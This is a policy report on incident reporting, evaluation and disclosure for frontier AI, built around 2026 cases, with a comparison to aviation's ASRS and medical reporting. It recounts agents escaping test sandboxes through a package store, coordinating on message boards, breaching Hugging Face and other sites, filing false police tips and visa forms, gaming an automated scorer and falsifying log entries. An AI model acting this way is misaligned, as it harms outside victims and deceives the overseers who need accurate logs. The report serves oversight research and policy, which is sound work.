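# Confidential, independent, international and public mechanisms for frontier AI safety

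## The four mechanisms and the problem they address

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Most of what outsiders know about the safety of those models comes from the companies themselves. Four mechanisms are meant to give outsiders more information, though some exist only in outline. In confidential incident reporting, a developer or one of its employees tells an authority or a trusted third party that something went wrong, and nobody publishes the report. In independent evaluation, people the developer does not employ examine a model or the developer itself. In review between national authorities, one country's officials examine, repeat or receive the findings of another's. In public reporting, a developer or an authority publishes safety information that anyone can read.

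### The information gap

A developer holds the logs of what its models did, the models it has not released, and the staff who can explain both. The people who bear the risk usually have none of these, and neither do many of those who could act on it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can take actions such as running code or visiting websites on its own, gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August while reviewing 50 petabytes of data, and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that it should have been much quicker.

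The last month of that delay arose because OpenAI wanted to finish its own investigation first, as Fischer and Presta explain in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). OpenAI had not identified the breach before August either, so a rule requiring companies to pass on what they know would have eliminated that last month of delay but not the delay in June and July.

Even developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they keep much of what they do know proprietary. As a result, policymakers may have to decide about a risk before they have clear evidence of it, which the report calls an "evidence dilemma".

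*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that users, insurers, investors and policymakers are affected by systems they can barely scrutinise. Most outside assessment rests on public information and public products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what is published. The paper predicts that public products will reveal less over time. A developer may run its most dangerous systems only in-house, or sell them only to selected customers. It may withhold details that would help criminals get round its safeguards. A capable model may also perform badly in a test on purpose. The paper argues for auditing, and its lead author works at an institute that wants audits made compulsory, so its remedy needs more scrutiny than its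 description of the problem, which agrees with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Publishing everything would not be a sensible solution. Some of the secrecy protects trade secrets, but some protects the public, as when a company withholds its analysis of how a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

Governments have also lacked information. As an example, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, cite early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Aviation regulators, by contrast, have the authority to conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology.

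Even after a company discloses an incident, outsiders often learn little. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold collected 59 public cases, dating from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures gave the full root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells AI security, and its collection covers only public incidents, so the figures don't show how many never became public.

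### Incidents, tests and documents

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke the limits set for it. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined one type more strictly in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Under their definition, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight, even if no outsider is harmed. If an attacker plants text that redirects the agent, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed and the attack as the main cause.

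An event can be an incident to engineers without creating a duty to tell anyone. In one case, an Anthropic test model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that nobody had hacked the model and that the department's systems were never compromised, so the older vocabulary of cybersecurity fits the case badly. US state laws define a reportable incident much more narrowly, and Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met their definition.

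A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. For example, an agent might find a way out of its test environment, and an engineer might close it before the agent uses it. The weakness was still real, and ten such events at five companies would reveal more about it than one accident.

An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation running it. An audit is an independent evaluation that checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. In an embedded assessment, the evaluators have access like that of employees, usually on the developer's premises. National testing bodies are government units that test AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US's CAISI, a centre within NIST.

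This report often refers to safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a document the developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. For example, if a developer commits in its framework to testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, the system card should give the result, and an auditor can check whether the developer ran the test properly.

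### From promises to laws

In 2023 several developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations and let third parties look for vulnerabilities, and some promised the UK government early access to models. President Biden issued an executive order that year requiring developers to report the results of adversarial tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with one another. That June *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) described aviation's confidential reporting system as an example of how to encourage reports, and California enacted a frontier AI law, SB 53, later that year. The EU's AI Act now requires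 developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. US federal measures remain voluntary. An order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government early access to a model, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly authorises no compulsory licensing. In September six companies signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors. Democrats take control of Congress in 2027 and may legislate, though this is likely to be difficult, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

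### Five questions about each mechanism

All four mechanisms move information from one group of people to another, so the same five questions apply to each.

| Mechanism | Who produces the information? | Who receives it? | How soon? | Who can check it? | Who can act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential incident reporting | The developer or one of its employees | An authority or a trusted third party | By the legal deadline where one exists (24 hours or 15 days in California); otherwise when the reporter chooses | The recipient, if it can demand logs and has staff who understand them | The recipient, if it has legal powers; other developers, if the recipient passes on the lessons |
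| Independent evaluation | Outside evaluators, within the access they have | Usually the developer first; then a regulator or the public, often in shortened form | Before a release, at intervals, or after an incident | Another evaluator with the same access | The developer; customers, insurers and investors; a regulator that sees the findings |
| Review between national authorities | A national testing body or a regulator | Its counterpart abroad | At once for an urgent warning; later for a repeated test | The counterpart, if it can obtain the same model and data | Each government, within its own powers |
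| Public reporting | The developer, sometimes an authority | Anyone | With a model's release, or after an incident, often when the publisher chooses | Anyone, but mostly against other public information | Customers, journalists, legislators and courts |

Verification is the weak point in most rows of the table. Regulators who receive confidential reports and readers of system cards both start with the developer's account. Evaluators can examine a model themselves, but only within the access they have. Access also differs between countries. The US and Britain have arrangements to test models before release, while Singapore's agreement with Anthropic covers technical exchanges and incident response but not priority access to unreleased models. Governments without that access depend partly on what governments with it choose to share. Two governments can also set up an alert channel to warn each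 other of serious AI incidents.

The last column also has conditions. Kolt and colleagues list what a government recipient needs: security good enough to protect the information, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. Setting up an official mailbox does not by itself meet any of these conditions. Similarly, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses separate criteria in rating reporting systems for whether an official channel exists and whether official records show that anyone has received or handled a specific incident.

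Employees complicate the first column because they may know things that their employer has not reported. Miles Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* treats whistleblower protection as a third source of evidence, alongside transparency and external assessment, because both of those are imperfect. If whistleblowers are strongly protected, employees' silence is some evidence that flagrant violations are not taking place.

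### Four different jobs

Much of the disagreement over these mechanisms arises because people expect them to do different jobs. The first is finding failures by noticing that a model did something wrong or could. The second is learning from a failure by working out why it happened and sharing the lesson with everyone who runs similar systems. The third is assigning responsibility by deciding who should have prevented the failure and who should bear the cost. The fourth is stopping a dangerous activity, perhaps before the facts are clear.

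The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws related distinctions in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It separates the continuous exchange of information among companies, researchers and governments from formal notices to an authority after an event, and both from the work of containing an incident in real time. The Forum prefers to leave the reporting of near misses voluntary, which suits its members because they would bear any duty to report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research institute GovAI, instead recommends making these reports mandatory. The Forum also warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, and this is true whether or not the duty covers near misses.

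The first conflict between these jobs is over timing. An authority needs an early report to find a failure quickly, even if it has little detail, but investigators need a thorough report to learn from the failure, and that takes longer. Lehane said that some governments want a deep analysis before OpenAI contacts them, while others want to know as soon as the company does. Reporting forms differ for the same reason. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds no consensus on whether a report should support a full analysis of causes or only identify an event that deserves investigation. The European Commission handles this by asking for the likely cause first and the definitive cause in a final report.

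Candour is the other source of conflict. A useful report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, and Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value those same details. A safe harbour is a promise not to use all or part of a good-faith report to punish the reporter. It may bring in more reports, but it also takes evidence away from those who assign responsibility. Assigning responsibility is already hard when AI agents are involved. The main US computer-crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta see no clear responsible party when an AI system acted by itself.

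Stopping a dangerous AI system requires power over the system or its developer. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), once EU authorities establish a breach of the AI Act, they can fine the company and require it to withdraw a model, recall it or restrict access to it. A bill before the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The same bill would require companies to report covered incidents to the department within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but a dangerous system could cause considerable harm before the report is due.

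Each mechanism suits some of these tasks better than others. Confidential reporting is mainly for learning, because people will tell a recipient they trust about mistakes they would not describe in public. Independent evaluation is mainly for finding failures, and an audit also helps assign responsibility because it measures conduct against a standard. Review between authorities lets a second team look for what the first one missed, and an alert channel may help another government stop a problem in time. Public reporting puts a developer's claims on record, which helps assign responsibility, and it can spread lessons to people whom no confidential channel reaches.

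Even when a company reports an incident to the right authority, most of the work can also remain undone. OpenAI notified the EU authorities after its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Stronger rules could require both. It is less clear whether any one mechanism, however strong, could do all four jobs, because the confidentiality that encourages a company to admit a mistake can also keep the facts from the people harmed by it.

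## How the AI incidents of 2026 became known

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but could not tell whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had records that would have identified them, but it did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. Accounts from Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators show almost day by day how the information emerged.

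### Warnings inside OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, and agents could fetch software only through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog.

Agents had been misusing Artifactory for two months by then, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried and failed to get online through it. By 13 May agents were leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. A team at OpenAI saw some of this around that time.

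Two clearer warnings followed. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and the next day responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the compromised copy offline, reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered.

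JFrog heard about the flaw within days because software companies routinely report flaws to one another. The agents' behaviour took much longer to become public. OpenAI described the May activity at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, about ten weeks after its team had noticed some of it.

### From the attack to OpenAI's announcement

On 8 July agents got online again. Two days later one of them found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them to the message board. By 13 July the agents had obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

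Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and that it had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anyone can download. When staff submitted the attack records to commercial models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used an openly available model on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

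OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later it received an alert that agents had been attacking its own infrastructure. These attacks played no part in the Hugging Face breach, but staff investigating them found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and it had seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own records of the breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the breach.

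Neither company could have made the match alone. Hugging Face had traces of an intruder it could not identify, and OpenAI had the stolen credentials but did not know how its agents had used them. The match also depended on luck, since the alert that started OpenAI's search concerned a different attack.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had caused the breach. The announcement was quick, but parts of it later needed correction or context. OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally, and only the August report explained how indirect that discovery was. OpenAI also described one of the models as "pre-release", but in an update a week later it said this model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. In the same update, it disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during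 the incident.

### What governments knew

OpenAI also notified the European Commission. A Commission spokesman confirmed this on 23 July but would not discuss the details, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The following week, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before the public heard, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, later demanded detailed information from both companies, according to Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

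California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, had a frontier AI law in force, SB 53, but it did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

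Other American officials had to ask OpenAI for information. Several state attorneys general wrote to the company on 4 August, and their letter, issued by the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026), cites articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware. Representative Greg Casar of Texas sent questions on 10 August. The reply, which he received on 31 August, referred him to the Black Hat presentation, which anyone could already watch. In a second letter, Representative Casar's office (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for.

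Officials in Brussels therefore received private notice before the announcement, while a member of Congress waited three weeks for an answer based partly on public material. OpenAI told Bloomberg it had also been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, so some American officials may have known more than these letters suggest.

### The August reports

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's report gives the fullest account of the company's actions. In it, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says that a separate review of how it responds to misbehaving models is still under way.

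Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the outside analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board during the period they studied, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI's July announcement said that the models had wanted the test's solutions, and its August report again describes agents looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had unsolvable tasks and believed they were unsolvable, so they were looking for a way to make a cheat look legitimate. The two explanations suggest different remedies, because better protection for the answers would do little to stop agents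 from trying to fool the scorer.

The investigators explain what they could and could not examine. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request, all about the models and the test they were taking. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

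The investigators' account would also have been weaker, and based on a narrower sample, if they had spent only the planned two days on OpenAI's premises. The company invited them back twice. During the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They say each return visit led them to expand and revise the report significantly.

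Even with six days, they had to rely on AI for much of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

No independent public account yet covers what OpenAI's managers knew before the attack and what they did about it. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser, and it assisted OpenAI's lawyers. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained to OpenAI about its reported restrictions on independent auditing of the failures.

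### Other incidents and their delays

People with no connection to OpenAI revealed its next major case. From 24 May its agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers, as another message board. According to Willison, a moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam, agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and activity stopped on 22 June except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July. Reuters reported on 4 September that Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and other researchers had found the traces in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity.

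OpenAI confirmed the case the next day. It acknowledged that it had not disclosed it publicly and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its leadership had known for weeks. Willison presumes the activity stopped in June because OpenAI shut the agents down, which would mean that someone there knew much earlier. The activity could also have stopped because a training run ended.

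The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission has confirmed receiving an incident report on the wiki but will not say when it did so. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew of another incident, known as "RubyGems", but had received no formal report of it from OpenAI.

These disclosures led to a dispute about what OpenAI should have disclosed and to whom. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. The reply fairly describes what a report on one incident covers, but it also shows how a company can answer a question about one incident without disclosing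 another.

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own runs days after OpenAI's July announcement, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, dates the misconfigured tests back to April.

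Anthropic then widened the search to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found no further cases as severe as those three, so it began looking for milder ones. Those it found included the visa applications and a false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police through a public website, claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes other cases in which models obtained some public data without paying the usual fee, or exploited a flaw to use a university's public tool.

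Anthropic said it had notified every agency involved but did not name them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that the State Department itself gave the dates of the visa applications. The police gave the dates of the tip.

The table includes the Hugging Face breach for comparison. The delay is a range where only the month is known, and a dash marks a missing date.

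| Incident | Occurred | Developer found it | Those affected heard from the developer | Became public | Delay in days | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 9 from first intrusion to notice | Victim, then developer |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From 24 May 2026 | Weeks before 5 September | — | 4 September | 103 to publication | Outside researchers, through the press |
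| Australian health-statistics portal (OpenAI) | June 2026 | August | 10 September | September | 72–101 to notice | Developer |
| Three organisations breached (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | July | — | 30 July | 91–120 to publication | Developer |
| 19 visa applications (Anthropic) | August 2025 | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 403–433 to notice | Developer |
| One further visa application (Anthropic) | May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 130–160 to notice | Developer |
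| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 81 to notice | Developer |

Most of the longest delays came before the developer knew that anything had happened. In Philadelphia, Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days to find the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, and *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) separates the two months before detection from the nine days that followed. A reporting deadline could have shortened only those nine days, and only the last month of the delay in the Australian case. It would have barely shortened the delay for the 19 visa applications, which went unnoticed for more than a year.

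If the rules had covered the wiki incident, a reporting deadline would have helped more there, because OpenAI's leadership knew about it for weeks before the public did. But a wiki full of unwanted messages does not clearly qualify as serious harm. The Next Web points out that no reporting deadline obviously applies when agents behave in ways nobody intended but cause no measurable damage.

The victims were poorly placed to work out where the incidents came from. Hugging Face had a security team and a detailed record of the attack but still could not identify the source. The wiki's moderator saw the edits nine days after they began and took them for spam. In Philadelphia, the website's spam filter stopped the tip. This prevented harm to the murder investigation, but it also meant that no investigator saw the tip and wondered who had sent it.

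No government testing body was the first to find any of the incidents in the table. The UK AI Security Institute had shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long and complex cyber operations, and OpenAI cited that work in its July announcement. The institute's test was a useful warning about the model's capabilities, but it did not show British officials what agents were doing inside OpenAI.

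### Incidents missing from the record

Like Manifold's collection of public cases, the table cannot show how often such incidents happen. Five of its seven rows come from developers searching their own records, most of them after the Hugging Face breach drew attention to the problem. A run of disclosures in the autumn could mean that agents were behaving worse or that companies had started looking. The visa applications support the second explanation, since they were the earliest incident in the table, in August 2025, but appeared in the news in October 2026.

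Outside researchers also keep finding more cases. Within days of the wiki report, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). Volunteers were still finding new ones a day later (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). These researchers can find only what agents leave on public pages, so they would miss an agent that reads private files and posts nothing.

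Comparing companies by the incidents they disclose is just as unreliable, because a company that searches thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. In July KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not mean they had none. By September, according to Mission Local, Meta had disclosed incidents in which its systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations.

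The delays in the table are probably shorter than those for incidents in general. An incident enters the record only after somebody finds it, so the incidents that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing. For example, if an agent misused a website in May 2026 and nobody notices until 2028, current averages can't include that delay of about two years.

Developers' logs may be incomplete too. Wijk and colleagues estimate that more than 7% of the transcripts they examined contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified to show a different command from the one they had run. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. But the technique worked, and the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler uses.

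## Confidential reporting in aviation and medicine

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control instruction while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of this accident, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

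People who want confidential reporting for AI often suggest copying ASRS. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compare reporting in nine industries and describe ASRS as the gold standard for voluntary systems. But they say it is unclear whether it suits AI, since an attempt to copy it for American railways went badly.

### How the aviation system handles a report

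The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect the reports itself. It opened a programme in 1975 and received no reports for six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive them. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so admitting a mistake to it was risky. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. NASA has done so since April 1976, largely at the FAA's expense.

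Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else who has seen something unsafe may report it. Most reports come from pilots. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, of which airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 and controllers sent 266. Airlines can also forward copies of reports from their internal systems.

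Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which an analyst can use to phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip without keeping a copy, deletes any other identifying details and destroys the original report. The FAA says that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management. *Confidential reporting*, an article about bringing the practice into medicine, distinguishes it from anonymous reporting because an independent body knows who the reporter is, at least for a while. If reports were anonymous, NASA's analysts could not ask a pilot what the cockpit display had shown.

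The returned strip also proves that the pilot filed a report, which matters if the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule. The FAA can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
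- The pilot reported within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

This protection is narrower than immunity. The FAA cannot use the report as evidence, but it can still pursue the violation if it learns about it from another source. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with a broken rule, so fear of penalties cannot explain all the reporting.

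Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Many are retired pilots, controllers or mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. If a report describes a hazard, the analysts send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that could fix it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or an FAA office, but NASA cannot order anyone to act.

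Most reports go no further than this first reading. Fewer than 20% enter the searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. In an undated article, InvestigateWest quotes the system's director as saying that its funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept increasing. At that time, about ten part-time experts read the reports.

### Documented fixes and accident rates

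By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. Some alerts led to small, specific fixes. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could mistake for part of an active taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged a correction.

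The best overall evidence is a tally in a presentation by NASA (2008), which records 842 responses to alerts between 1999 and 2007.

| Response to the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Took action because of it | 250 |
| Disputed the facts | 140 |
| Started action but had not finished | 101 |
| Had already started action before it arrived | 89 |
| Still investigating | 60 |
| Had too little information to act | 51 |
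| Agreed with the facts but saw no problem | 51 |
| No response expected | 42 |
| Had no authority over the matter | 30 |
| Agreed but could not fix it | 28 |

About 30% of the responses report a completed action, and another 12% an unfinished one. NASA issued 2,159 alerts in those years, so many may have gone unanswered. Action was more common at the start. In the system's first three months, Charles Billings, one of its founders at NASA, counted 108 responses to 130 alerts, with action under way in 70 cases. Even at the lower rate, hundreds of hazards received attention because someone reported them, although the tally does not measure how serious each one was.

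NASA also says ASRS had considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical stages of a flight, and was key to developing training that teaches crews to work together and question one another. These claims are plausible, but NASA runs the system, and other people and evidence contributed to the same reforms.

There is no comparable evidence that ASRS reduced the accident rate. NASA says the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. The whole country adopted the system at once, so there was no similar group of airlines without it to compare against. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

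### Why reports cannot show how often things go wrong

The number of reports equals the number of events times the average number of reports per event. Measuring how dangerous flying is requires the number of events and the number of flights, but ASRS records only the reports.

A change in the number of reports NASA receives does not by itself show that flying has become more or less dangerous. The annual total rose from 45,603 in 2007 to 106,087 in 2023. Incidents may have become more common, but people may also have become more willing to report them, and NASA had made reporting easier by opening an online form in October 2007. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's flying.

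The people who report are also not a random sample. The FAA notes that some people have never heard of the system, motivation differs between groups, and a reporter who has broken a rule may describe events in a way that reduces their own blame. NASA does not check most accounts. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends. However, a single accurate report of a confusing chart is enough to justify looking at the chart, and the FAA considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards.

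NASA also ran a separate survey of pilots to track safety incidents, but Wood (2009) reports in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* that a review advised against using the results to measure rates or trends. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* reviewed 25 reporting systems outside medicine and found no universally accepted terms for the events they collect, so counts from different systems may not be comparable.

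### What happened when hospitals copied it

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) brought medical errors to wide attention in the United States, and reformers soon turned to aviation for ideas. NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs built a Patient Safety Reporting System modelled on ASRS. Congress then passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created patient safety organisations, outside bodies to which hospitals and clinicians can voluntarily send reports. The Act protects most of that material from use in lawsuits. Medicine has dozens of these organisations, whereas aviation has a single national recipient, NASA.

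Legal protection addresses a real concern. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if their reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. However, the survey may overstate the effect on actual reporting, because filling in a form after a long shift takes more effort than expressing willingness to report.

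Under-reporting has persisted in medicine. *Incident reporting and patient safety* cites Billings, who concluded after 20 years of ASRS that reporting systems capture only a fraction of incidents and that counting them is largely a waste of time. The article adds that hospitals' monthly totals show little except how willing staff are to report. Voluntary reports can also be a small share of the reports an official system receives. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's main database, because the law requires them to.

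The evidence that incident reports led to change is weaker in hospitals than in aviation. The Health Care Blog's *Another Look* (2009) argues that many of aviation's lessons, including checklists and simulator training, served medicine well, but that the "unquestioning embrace" of incident reporting was a mistake. This is one critic's judgement, but the mix of reports makes it plausible. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% major harm. These reports may contain valuable warnings, but somebody has to find them among thousands of minor events and then persuade busy ward staff to work differently.

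NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for American railways, so railway staff had the same trusted recipient as pilots. But only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective. The companies therefore needed a reason to join as well as a trustworthy recipient.

### Choices that every reporting system faces

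Wei and Heim examined US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems are designed both to help people learn from failures and to hold companies responsible for them, because the two goals usually require opposite features. Many industries therefore run several systems side by side.

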